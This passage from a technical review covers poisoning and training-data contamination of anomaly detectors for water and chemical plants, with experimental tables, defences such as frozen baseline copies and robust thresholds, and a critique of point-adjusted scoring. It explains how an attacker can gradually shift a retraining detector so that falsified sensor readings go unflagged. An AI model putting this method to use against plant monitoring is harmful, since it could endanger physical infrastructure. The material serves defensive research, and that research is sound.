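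For the December paper, the team kept seven of the ten attacks, all on tank levels, and dropped the three that falsified flow or pressure readings. They also stopped using the recorded attack data, because the SWaT recordings contain only the false readings. A real attacker would also know the true readings, and attempts to reconstruct them were too imprecise. Instead, the team simulated each attack by making the same kind of change to a stretch of normal data. In these simulations, the false level differed from the true one by 83% to 100% of the sensor's normal range.

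Neither paper isolates the change that reversed the result, and the December paper doesn't cite the February one. The new attack data is the most likely explanation. In both papers, tests on artificial waves showed that a detector learns to accept an abnormal value inside the usual range much more readily than one above it. If the simulated attacks went less far outside the range than the recorded ones, they would have been easier to hide. But the two papers measure the size of an attack differently, so this is hard to check.

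The number of signals is a less likely cause. For two of the attacks, the December detector read the same four signals that had been enough to block poisoning in February, but both attacks succeeded. Defenders should therefore not rely on the February advice that a few related signals are enough.

### Seven attacks on SWaT

For each attack, the December detector read three or four signals, and the attacker falsified one of them. Kravchik and colleagues varied the sequence length, which is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together. They counted the poison in samples, each a stretch of false readings long enough to cover a normal cycle of the process. They gave up on an attack after 300 attempts to extend the poison.

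| Sequence length | Attacks accepted after interpolation | Attacks accepted after back-gradient optimisation | Average samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 15.0 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 19.7 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts for interpolation. It covers the six attacks that this method hid at every length.

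Longer sequences made poisoning slower and sometimes stopped it. The sequences overlap, so each false reading appears in many of them, and the detector has to reconstruct it acceptably in all of them. In a longer sequence, the false reading has to fit with more neighbouring readings.

The attack that interpolation failed to hide at the longer lengths was a slow fall in a reported tank level. At the usual threshold of 0.2, one or two samples hid it at every length, because a slow change leaves only a small residual. The team therefore repeated the test at 0.1, and the attack then succeeded only at a length of two. They also tested two other attacks at 0.1, and the table includes those stricter results. The other four attacks were tested at 0.2, so the table probably makes the detector look weaker than it would have been at a uniform 0.1.

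### A stricter threshold, longer sequences and a second detector

A lower detection threshold makes poisoning harder. The attacker must shift the model further before the detector stops flagging the planned attack, and each poisoned sample can shift the model only a little without raising an alarm. When Kravchik and colleagues lowered the threshold step by step for one attack, the attacker needed more and more samples, until poisoning failed.

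They also found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms. Their usual setting was four times that, so the attacker succeeded partly because the detector was more lenient than necessary. A plant with strong drift might need a higher threshold. It also has the most reason to retrain, and if its engineers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, they make poisoning easier.

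Longer sequences made ordinary detection only slightly worse. Across all the attacks in the SWaT dataset, the average F1 was 0.846 when the detector processed one moment at a time and between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of length 10 to 40.

The team's other proposal was to run two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and to raise an alarm if either detector does. An attacker then has to poison both without triggering either. The team tested this with interpolation on artificial waves, using sequence lengths of 2 and 22.

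| Size of the planned attack | Samples to poison the short-sequence detector | Samples to poison the long-sequence detector | Samples to poison both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 62 |

The original training set was equal in length to ten samples, so 62 samples are more than six times the data the detector first learned from. That is a large gain, but the attack still succeeded, and the slightly smaller attack needed only 12 samples against the pair. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the pair, which would be at least as high as the noisier detector's.

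The detector's design also limits which attacks poisoning can make it accept. The network's last layer can only produce values between −1 and 1, while normal readings lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Given unlimited time, the researchers could make the model accept any attack on the artificial waves except those that required outputs outside the network's range. A narrower output range would protect more but would leave less room for legitimate drift.

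### A frozen copy of the original detector

All three defences slow the attacker down, but none of them compares the retrained detector with the original, so small changes can still add up. A plant can guard against this by keeping a copy of the original detector that never retrains.

Suppose a detector has learned that a tank level is normally 0.5 and accepts readings within 0.2 of that. Each retraining moves the learned level halfway towards the data the detector has accepted. An attacker reports 0.7, the highest reading the detector accepts, so retraining raises the learned level to 0.6. The attacker then reports 0.8, and the detector accepts this reading, which would have raised an alarm before the retraining.

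The frozen copy's learned level is still 0.5, so it doesn't flag the 0.7 but does flag the 0.8, which is 0.3 away. However many times the working detector retrains, the attacker can't report anything above 0.7 without setting off the copy.

Legitimate drift would also set off the frozen copy. If engineers raise the tank's set point to 0.8, the copy will keep raising alarms although nothing is wrong. An alarm therefore shows only that the readings have moved far from the original baseline. As with a broken tank balance, someone has to find the cause before the new data goes into training.

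A frozen copy also ages, and one as outdated as Zizzo and colleagues' 2015 model was by 2019 would be useless as a safeguard. The plant therefore has to replace the copy periodically with one trained on verified data. The plant can also give the copy a wider tolerance than the working detector. With a tolerance of 0.4, the copy in the example would accept levels up to 0.9, which allows for more drift but gives an attacker the same extra room. None of the poisoning experiments on industrial detectors described here included a frozen copy, so only the reasoning above supports using one.

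### How fast a detector should forget

The example also depends on how quickly the detector replaces old data with new. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked this out for a very simple detector that takes the average of its training data as the centre of normal behaviour and flags anything further away than a fixed radius. Let $D$ be how far the attacker has moved the centre, measured in radii, after adding $i$ points to a detector that started with $n$. If the detector keeps all the data it has ever seen, then

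$$D \leq \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If it keeps only the equivalent of $n$ points and lets the older ones fade out, the attacker can reach

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

With 1,000 original points, an attacker must add at least 19,000 points to move the centre by three radii if the detector keeps all its points, but only 3,000 if it discards old ones. The number of added points grows exponentially with distance in the first detector and linearly in the second. The detector that keeps all its points is safer because each new point has less influence than the one before, but for the same reason it hardly adapts to drift.

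The tank detector corresponds to $n = 2$, so each retraining moves it by half its tolerance. With $n = 20$, each retraining would move it by a twentieth, and the attacker would need ten times as many retrainings. The detector would also take about ten times as long to learn a genuine change in the process.

Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new data, while the rest is genuine and keeps pulling the centre back. The expected displacement then never exceeds

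$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

however long the attack lasts. At a share of 5%, the limit is about 0.05 of a radius. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it fits network traffic, where many users contribute data, better than it fits a water plant. While an attacker controls a tank's only level sensor, every reading of that level is false. The limit helps only if the attacker falsifies the sensor for a small part of the time that the training data covers.

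Their last safeguard, which is close to keeping a frozen copy, reloads a safe earlier version of the model and suspends learning if the false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit. Poisoning tends to push the centre away from genuine data, so false alarms can reveal it. With a 5% share and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the attacker can expect to move the centre by at most 0.06 of a radius. The theory assumes that the average of the genuine data stays constant. In a drifting plant it changes, so false alarms there might only mean that the season has changed.

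### Knowledge, patience and missing reactions

The December results apply to a very capable attacker, who knows the detector's parameters and when it retrains. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule would have to keep supplying poisoned readings until the plant retrains on them. The experiment does limit the attacker in other ways. The attacker controls only one sensor, can't touch the network behind the PLC, and has to keep every poisoned reading below the threshold.

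Time is probably a larger obstacle for the attacker than knowledge. If a plant retrained once a week and took in one poisoned sample each time, an attacker who needed 20 samples, the average at a sequence length of 30, would have to falsify readings for almost five months. The 62 samples needed against the pair of detectors would take more than a year. Kravchik and colleagues point out that during a long campaign, ordinary drift could undo the poisoning and an operator would have more chances to notice it. A technician who recalibrated or replaced the sensor could also end the attack.

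Short sequences are more worrying, because at a length of two, interpolation hid four of the seven attacks with a single sample. Operators can easily avoid this by using longer sequences, which hardly affect detection.

The effect of using recordings is harder to judge. As in Jia and colleagues' experiment, the other recorded signals don't change when a false reading would make the PLC act differently. We therefore can't tell from the December experiment whether the poison would still have looked normal once the plant had reacted to it, or whether it would have disrupted the plant and exposed the attacker.

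### Poisoning a plant that reacts

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) first extended the tests on recordings to two attacks from BATADAL and one from WADI. At every sequence length from 2 to 30, at least one of the two methods made the detector accept the attack.

The researchers then used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. Twenty control loops keep it stable, so it responds to false readings as a working plant would. They devised four attacks, each falsifying one sensor to try to force a safety shutdown. The detector used a sequence length of 20.

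| Attack | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to give the operators useful warning. So poisoning works on a process that reacts, at least in simulation, and it didn't take many samples.

The poisoning took a great deal of preparation. The control loops counteracted the false readings and caused abrupt changes in other signals, which set off the detector. The poisoned data could also shut the plant down too early. The same attack caused a shutdown at some moments and failed at others, depending on the state of the process. The team therefore used data from many simulated runs to train extra models for each attack, which predicted how the plant would respond. Back-gradient optimisation was too erratic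 to use on the live simulation.

Kravchik and colleagues conclude that attacks tested only on fixed recordings don't perform the same way on a process that responds. Their result could make attacks look harder than they usually are, because this process may be unusually hard to manipulate given its robust controllers, as they note. It could also make attacks look too easy, because a real attacker wouldn't have their simulator and would need an accurate one of the target plant to rehearse like this.

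The 2022 paper also tests how much the attacker needs to know about the detector, again using artificial waves. Much of the poison still worked when the detector used a different training algorithm from the one the attacker had assumed. The text gives success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative algorithms. In the detailed results, however, the poison worked on the original detector in only 16 cases, and it also worked on the alternatives in 13 and 9 of those, or 81% and 56%. The lower percentages seem to come from counting each original success twice.

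Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, although it shrank that network's residuals by a similar amount. This supports pairing detectors of different types, at least against attackers who don't know about the second one.

The 2022 paper repeats the earlier results for the three defences but doesn't test those defences on the chemical plant. An attacker there would have to fool two detectors while the controllers react, which might be much harder than fooling them on artificial waves.

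### Learning thresholds that resist poison

More recent work tries to make the learning step less sensitive to false data. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector for electricity meters in a neighbourhood of 200 houses. The detector reduces all the meters' readings to one daily figure and learns an upper and a lower threshold from past deviations of that figure. Poisoned training data widens the gap between the thresholds, so later attacks can fall between them undetected.

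How far the thresholds move depends on how the learning step penalises errors. Suppose it fits a single value to four genuine deviations of 1 and a poisoned one of 6. If it minimises squared errors, the result is the mean, 2, which is double what it would be without the false value. If it minimises absolute errors, the result is the median, 1, and the false value has no effect. Some methods also reduce a point's influence the further it lies from the rest, eventually to zero.

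Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee derive which penalty suits each strength of poisoning, and report that their choice reduces the harm undetected attacks can do. The attacker in their tests doesn't know the detector and falsifies a varying number of meters by varying amounts. Abedzadeh's dissertation extends the evaluation to water meters.

In related work, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee warn in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection* that some robust methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when nobody has tampered with the training data. A method that ignores unusual values will also ignore rare but legitimate ones, such as doubled electricity use during a cold spell. Since poisoning is rare, a plant would face this drawback nearly all the time.

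It is also doubtful that such methods would work well against the patient attacker in the retraining experiments. They protect against training values that stand out from the rest, but poison that has already passed the detector doesn't stand out much. After several rounds of retraining, the false values may even be the majority. In the meter example, if three of the five deviations are 6, the median is also 6. A frozen copy would still register the change, because it compares the new data with a baseline the attacker never influenced.

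*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, in its 2026 review of earlier work, finds little research on poisoning compared with evasion. It lists only a handful of poisoning studies on industrial detectors, including one on a new attack that plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness the attacker can exploit later. It also notes that many plants build their detectors from stored archives, which can contain records of attacks even if nobody has falsified a sensor to influence retraining.

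## Attack records mixed into the training archive

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, mixed attack records into supposedly normal training data from SWaT and trained eleven detectors on it to measure how much their performance dropped. When the added attack records equaled 1% of the normal ones, four of the five detectors that had scored best on clean data lost about half or more of their F1 score.

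### How attacks end up labeled as normal

In the simplest case, nobody notices an intrusion, so it goes unlabeled and engineers treat that day's records as normal. Wrong event times have a similar effect. The published start times for the 2019 SWaT attacks were late, so anyone who cut out the published intervals would have left the start of each attack in the "normal" data. An engineer who merges several exports from the historian may also include one from a day of security testing.

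*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) adds misconfigured equipment to the list. Even research datasets have this problem. According to *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026), 122 of the 259 files in a widely used Yahoo benchmark contain anomalies in the part meant for training.

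Stored values can also change after the plant has recorded them, through a fault in preprocessing or because an intruder has altered the historian.

### Eleven detectors, three kinds of corruption

Ozbek and colleagues imitated these problems in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal training data. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise slightly alters some of the normal records without adding any. None of the three methods involves the optimised poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues used against retrained detectors.

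The amount of corruption was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal training records. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of plant data. After each round of training, the team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on clean labeled data, then tested the detector on other clean data.

| Detector | What its score measures | Clean F1 | Attack data missed after clean training | Worst fall in F1 |
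|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 seconds of readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data is around a record, compared with around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | How much the directions to ten neighbours vary | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one moment | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
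| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal components | Error in rebuilding a record from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each sensor's value is, taken separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
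| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the main clusters of records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random cuts isolate a record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre computed without the most extreme records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The local outlier factor, angle-based and nearest-neighbour detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22 at their worst. This is no better than flagging every record, which would score 0.22 because attacks make up 12% of the test data.

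At low injection rates, random injection often degraded detectors more than similarity-targeted injection did. At 1%, random injection cut the F1 of the nearest-neighbour detector to 0.335 and that of the LSTM autoencoder to 0.440. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection severely degraded some detectors at 10%, but at that rate the "closest" records included about 72% of all the attack records available for training, so similarity no longer narrowed the selection much.

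Feature noise had little effect on any detector. But the noise was very weak, with a standard deviation only 15% of each sensor's own, so the result may not hold for larger or more persistent errors in stored readings.

### Why 1% can be enough

The nearest-neighbour detector gives a record $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \lVert x - x_{(5)} \rVert$$

where $x_{(5)}$ is the fifth-closest record in the training data. Suppose it monitors one tank level, the normal readings lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. An attack that pushes the level to 0.9 scores about 0.3 and raises an alarm. Now suppose the archive also contains five records from an earlier attack, with levels between 0.88 and 0.92. The new attack's fifth-closest record is then at most 0.02 away, and the detector accepts it.

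Five similar attack records are enough to make a new attack of the same kind look normal, whether the archive contains a thousand normal records or a million, because the detector uses only the nearest records. The local outlier factor has much the same weakness. Once the archive contains a few dozen similar attack records, a new one lies in a region as dense as its neighbours' and gets an ordinary score.

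Attack records have less effect on detectors that summarise the whole archive. If 1% of the records have a level of 0.9 and the rest average 0.5, the overall average rises only to 0.504. Principal components depend on how all the records vary together, so a small group usually changes them little. Each tree in the isolation forest is built from 256 records. If 1% of the archive is attacks, only two or three of those records would be attacks, and a few cuts can still separate them from the rest.

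This stability does not protect against an attacker who designs the false data. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning distorted detectors based on principal components.

### Training and testing on the same attacks

Ten of the eleven detectors examine one moment at a time, and for these the team split the records at random. Records from the same attack, seconds apart, could therefore end up in both the training and the test data. This doesn't matter much for the attack records when the detectors train only on normal data. Once the team injected attack records into the training data, however, the detectors were tested on attacks they had already learned to treat as normal.

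The nearest-neighbour detector used a sample of 50,000 training records, which at the 1% level would include about 500 from attacks. With one record for every 110 seconds of attack in the recording, SWaT's ten-hour attack alone would contribute about 300. If those 300 records made the detector miss that attack, its F1 would fall from 0.85 to about 0.25. A single long attack could therefore account for the entire drop, although the published results don't break it down by attack.

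Random injection takes a few records from nearly every attack, but a real labeling mistake would probably leave in records from a single attack. If engineers missed one 46-minute attack, the archive would contain about as many attack records as in the 1% test. The detector might then miss a repeat of that attack and still catch others, so the 1% test usually overstates the harm from one unnoticed incident.

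The LSTM autoencoder's training and test data kept their original order, but its injected records came from the randomly split data. The 30-second windows built from the injected records therefore combine moments that were not consecutive. A real unlabeled attack would be a continuous sequence, so the fall to 0.440 may not show how such an attack would affect the detector.

A chronological split avoids some of these problems. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, tests detectors only on the second half of each SWaT and WADI recording.

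The clean baseline is also in doubt. The data for the ten detectors contains 395,298 normal and 54,621 attack records. *DKD-KAN* (2026) gives the same counts for SWaT's four-day attack recording alone, while *SRLR* (2025) lists another 495,000 records from the seven normal days. Ozbek and colleagues say they combined the normal and attack files, but based on the counts, the normal week appears to be missing. If so, the "clean" training data came from the periods between attacks, when the plant was sometimes still recovering. The data would also lack the drift between SWaT's normal week and its attack period, and that absence may have raised the detectors' scores.

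### Clean thresholds and uneven tuning

The experiment also favors the defender because the team set every threshold using clean, correctly labeled examples of normal operation and attacks. Engineers who don't know that their archive contains attacks are unlikely to have such data. They would probably set the threshold from the archive, which can fail even if the attacks in it don't affect the model.

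Suppose a plant sets its alarm threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the training error, as Taormina and Galelli did, and the 1% of training records with the largest errors are attacks. The threshold then falls in the middle of the attack errors, so about half of similar attacks would go undetected. The small drops in performance for principal components and the isolation forest therefore show that the models are stable, but they don't show that a plant's whole detection system would be.

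The robust penalties that Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee tested on electricity meters can protect the threshold, but the most resistant one led to a false alarm every 45 days when the training data was clean. They recommend a milder penalty, which led to about one false alarm a year.

Ozbek and colleagues also tuned the detectors unequally. They tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, but left most of the others at or near their default settings. They chose the final neural configurations partly for their robustness to 10% similarity-targeted injection, which was also one of the tests, so the neural detectors may look more robust than they otherwise would. A better-tuned isolation forest might catch more attacks or be less stable.

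As configured, the four most stable detectors missed 29% to 42% of the attack data even after clean training, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor. Operators who trust their archive would therefore miss much more of the attack data by choosing one of those four. If they don't trust it, the principal components detector looks like a reasonable choice, because it still scored about 0.77 at its worst and took 1.5 seconds to train.

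### Results from networks and machines

The experiment covers only one plant, SWaT, and the closest comparisons come from computer networks and machinery. Nkashama and colleagues trained six neural detectors on network traffic containing up to 12% attack records. An ordinary autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.70 on an old dataset whose attacks are easy to distinguish, and from 0.60 to 0.23 on a newer one. The detectors' ranking varied between datasets. One detector's F1 fell by only 0.04 on the old dataset but by 0.15 on a revised version with the duplicates removed.

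They also modified the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z-c\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the compressed version of the record, $c$ is a centre learned during training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. That term pulls the compressed records together, leaving the network less freedom to represent unusual ones. With 12% contamination, the modified version scored 0.93 on the old dataset and 0.42 on the newer one, so it helped on both but left a large loss where attacks resembled normal traffic.

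*Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on data from trucks, ship engines, bearings and computer servers. The isolation forest was fairly insensitive to contamination on the truck data, as it was on SWaT. On the server data, contamination tended to hurt an autoencoder more when the anomalies were scattered than when they were tightly clustered. The relationship was weak, explaining about 16% of the variation, but it is another reason to expect records from many different attacks to do more harm than the same number from one attack.

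The isolation forest isn't stable on every dataset. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) compared detectors before and after removing suspicious records from the training data. On one network dataset, cleaning raised the isolation forest's average F1 from 0.24 to 0.70 and the local outlier factor's from 0.33 to 0.80, so contamination had evidently hurt both.

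*AdaTrendLike* (2026) also reports a relatively small performance loss on SWaT after moving 10% to 50% of the abnormal test samples into the training data. This result is for its own detector, which models slow trends separately.

### Cleaning the archive before training

Masakuna and colleagues' cleaning method uses the early stages of an autoencoder's training, when its reconstructions are still changing quickly. It trains the network for only ten rounds and records how closely each reconstruction matches the original after every round. If $s_i^{(t)}$ is the similarity for record $i$ after round $t$, the method calculates the changes

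$$\delta_i^{(t)} = s_i^{(t)} - s_i^{(t-1)}$$

and takes their standard deviation. Anomalies tend to have unusual values, which an isolation forest picks out for removal. The method doesn't need to know how many anomalies there are, and any detector can then train on the remaining data. Averaged over eight detectors and ten datasets, none of them from an industrial control system, it improved F1 by 11.2%.

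The method also removes normal records, even from clean data. Masakuna and colleagues report that it keeps at least 90% of normal records. If it kept only 90%, cleaning an archive with 1% contamination could discard about ten normal records for every attack record. The discarded normal records might include the only examples of a rare but normal event, so engineers should review the selected records before deleting them.

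Cleaning also becomes unreliable when attacks are common. Masakuna and colleagues' method performed poorly once anomalies exceeded about 23% of the data. Long attacks may cause problems at lower percentages because their records resemble one another. *ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of anomaly detectors, calls this masking and describes it as a problem for nearest-neighbour methods. SWaT's ten-hour attack contains over 34,000 records, which could easily look like a normal operating state.

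Other methods retrain the detector repeatedly. One removes the records with the highest anomaly scores after each round. Another compares each record's residual with and without that record in the training data, and treats the record as suspect if the model reconstructs it well only after training on it. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2023) reports that, on two machine datasets, this kind of refinement matched, and often beat, training on normal data alone.

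Donné and colleagues found no method that was best on all their data. Removing records worked better for sudden faults, while gradually reducing their weight worked better for slow wear. These methods can require training 12 to 50 autoencoders, which is practical for occasional retraining but not for continuous updates. They also found that labels for 5% of the clean data made one method competitive with the best, so data from a few carefully verified days of operation could be useful.

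### Checking where the records came from

Provenance checks establish where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it, whereas cleaning methods look for unusual values. In May 2025, US and partner agencies issued guidance, available from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), that recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage for AI training data. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* lists further measures, including cryptographic hashes and signed databases in which entries can be added but not changed.

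A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the plant stores the hash of each day's export separately, engineers can tell whether someone has altered the export since. This would expose the kind of later tampering that feature noise simulates, but not an unlabeled attack, because the records of that attack are an accurate copy of what the historian received.

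To find attack records in the archive, engineers have to compare it with other evidence, such as incident reports, maintenance logs and the dates of security tests. They should also remove the data from a period after each known attack, because its physical effects can outlast it. Checking whether changes in tank levels match the flows in and out could reveal some undocumented attacks, but many attacks don't disturb that balance, so an archive that passes the check may still contain attacks.

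## How far the experiments apply to working plants

The attacker had very different powers in the eight cases, so the sizes of the drops in score are poor evidence of which detector is weakest. The table lists those powers, the assumption that failed in each case and the remedy that researchers tested.

| Case | What the attacker could read and alter | What the attacker knew | Assumption that broke | Remedy tested |
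|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid classifiers | Read the whole dataset and changed features of recorded attacks | The data and features, but not the classifier | New attack records look like the old ones | Retraining on altered attacks, which raised F1 |
| Autoencoders on water networks | Read all or some sensors and falsified what the detector received, from a few sensors up to all of them | Everything, or only that the defender used deep learning | A disturbance leaves a large average residual | None in the original experiment |
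| Neural detector with rules | Falsified sensor readings and pump and valve states before they reached the PLC | The whole neural detector, but only "pass" or "fail" from the rules | Data that fools the neural detector breaks a rule | A separate classifier for altered data, which often missed subtle changes unless trained on them |
| Four published detectors, crude signals | Recorded some normal operation and replaced readings the detector used | Neither the physics nor the detector | False readings look unusual | None at first; later, a linear model with a check for low variation |
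| Classifiers facing new attacks | Disguised nothing | Nothing about the detector | Future attacks resemble past ones | Training on normal data only, in related work, with mixed results |
| Drift after training | No attacker | No attacker | Normal operation stays the same | Updates after confirmed false alarms, which cut them by half on SWaT and two thirds on WADI |
| Retrained autoencoders | Falsified one sensor before its readings reached the PLC | The detector's parameters and retraining schedule | Data that raised no alarm is safe to learn from | A lower threshold, longer sequences and paired detectors, which slowed the attacker |
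| Contaminated archive | Added attack records to the training data or altered normal ones | The features and the general method | The archive contains only normal operation | None |

When the attacker could falsify every reading, controlling the readings mattered more than knowing the detector. Full replay, which requires no knowledge of the detector, hid attacks from the autoencoder at least as well as the white-box method. On WADI, knowing the detector became valuable when the attacker could falsify only one PLC's sensors.

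### Where the cases disagree

Neither simple nor neural detectors held up consistently better across the cases. When the SWaT archive contained attack records, detectors based on principal components and histograms did almost as well as without them. The three simple detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours did worst, each missing more than about 70% of the attack data in at least one test, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. The neural detectors fell between these two groups. Under white-box concealment, simple and neural detectors failed about equally badly. On new types of attack in office traffic, a random forest did better than two neural networks.

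The basis of a detector's score explains these results better than whether the detector is neural. Stray records affect scores based on the whole archive less than scores based on a few neighbouring records, but an attacker who controls the readings can still search for values that the detector accepts as normal.

Studies also differ on how well retraining with altered attacks works. Anthi and colleagues found that retraining raised both classifiers' scores, while Mustafa and colleagues got one useful classifier out of three. Jia and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognise altered data and concluded that this generally works only when the alterations are large. The favourable results came from easier tests, which used versions of attacks already in the training data.

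A third disagreement concerns attackers who have to send the PLC and the detector the same false value. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that placed this restriction on an attack against an autoencoder. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and knew the plant's future states, but the researchers still found no effective attack, because the same false data had to fool the detector and cause physical harm. Kravchik and colleagues later succeeded under the same restriction by poisoning the detector first, including on a simulated chemical plant that reacted to the false readings.

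The restriction therefore probably protects a fixed detector better than one that retrains. Operators can impose it, at least partly, by having the detector read the same signals the PLC reads instead of the copies the PLC later sends to the SCADA system.

### The same few testbeds

Six of the eight cases use SWaT, WADI or BATADAL, and five of those six use data from SWaT or its simulator. The other two use a power-grid testbed and a gas-pipeline testbed, both from Mississippi State University. Most of what researchers know about these failures therefore comes from two universities' laboratories and one simulated water network.

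The laboratories tried to make their plants realistic. According to Jia and colleagues, SWaT's designers worked closely with engineers from PUB, Singapore's national water agency, and the testbed runs the same processes as a full-size treatment plant. But some features of the testbeds make detection easier than it would be at a working plant. WADI supplies its consumer tanks according to a preset demand pattern, while a real town's demand changes with the weather and the calendar. Jia and colleagues also report that readings on both testbeds leave their acceptable ranges only during attacks. At a working plant, a storm or a maintenance job could push a tank outside its usual range without an attack.

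Reusing one recording also lets detectors fit it gradually. Even if no team trains on SWaT's attacks, researchers keep the designs that score well on them and drop the others, so after ten years the surviving designs suit those particular attacks. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses the December 2015 data and gives F1 scores between 0.926 and 0.975 for five neural detectors. The plain autoencoder among them scored 0.934, compared with 0.867 for the one in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models*.

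Such scores are hard to compare because teams prepare the data differently. The 2026 paper lists 49,500 time steps for SWaT, while the full recording has 946,722 samples. *Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly detection research, uses WADI as an example of inconsistent reporting between papers.

Testing detectors on more kinds of plants would not fix every gap. Moriano and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed usually improved either how quickly a detector processes data or how it updates its model, but rarely both. A working plant needs both, because its detector has to catch attacks before they do harm and keep up with changes in the plant.

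### One flagged second counted as a whole attack

Many published scores also rely on a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected.

Suppose a day of readings, taken once per second, includes one ten-minute attack, and a detector flags one second of the attack and ten normal seconds.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
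|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as detected | 1 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Normal readings flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.003 | 0.99 |

The detector raises the same 11 flags in both columns, and ten of them are false. In a less extreme example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a detector that flagged a fifth of the anomalous data had an F1 of 0.32 without the rule and 0.85 with it.

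*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule on the grounds that operators need to know whether an anomaly occurred and care little how many readings exceed the threshold. That is true, but the rule gives one correct flag credit for 600 readings while counting one false flag as a single error.

A detector that flags readings at random benefits most. If it flags each reading with probability $p$, the chance that it flags at least one of the $n$ readings in an attack is

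$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 600$, the chance is 99.8%. The detector also flags 1% of normal readings, but if attacks make up 12% of the data, as in SWaT, its adjusted F1 is still about 0.96.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this on real recordings in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. They compared seven published detectors with random scores and two other baselines that had learned nothing. The table includes two of the seven detectors, GDN and USAD. GDN learns how the sensors relate to one another and had the highest F1 of the seven on both datasets. USAD uses a pair of autoencoders.

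| F1 score | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| Untrained neural network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven published detectors on both datasets. Without it, the random scores did about as well as flagging every reading. Adjusted F1 is a poor guide even to the ranking of real detectors. On SWaT, its correlation with unadjusted F1 was −0.59, although that figure came from only a few detectors.

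The untrained network is a more awkward result, because it did well without the rule. Its random weights are so small that its output $\hat{w}$ is close to zero for any stretch of readings $w$, so its anomaly score is

$$\lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert^2 \approx \lVert w \rVert^2$$

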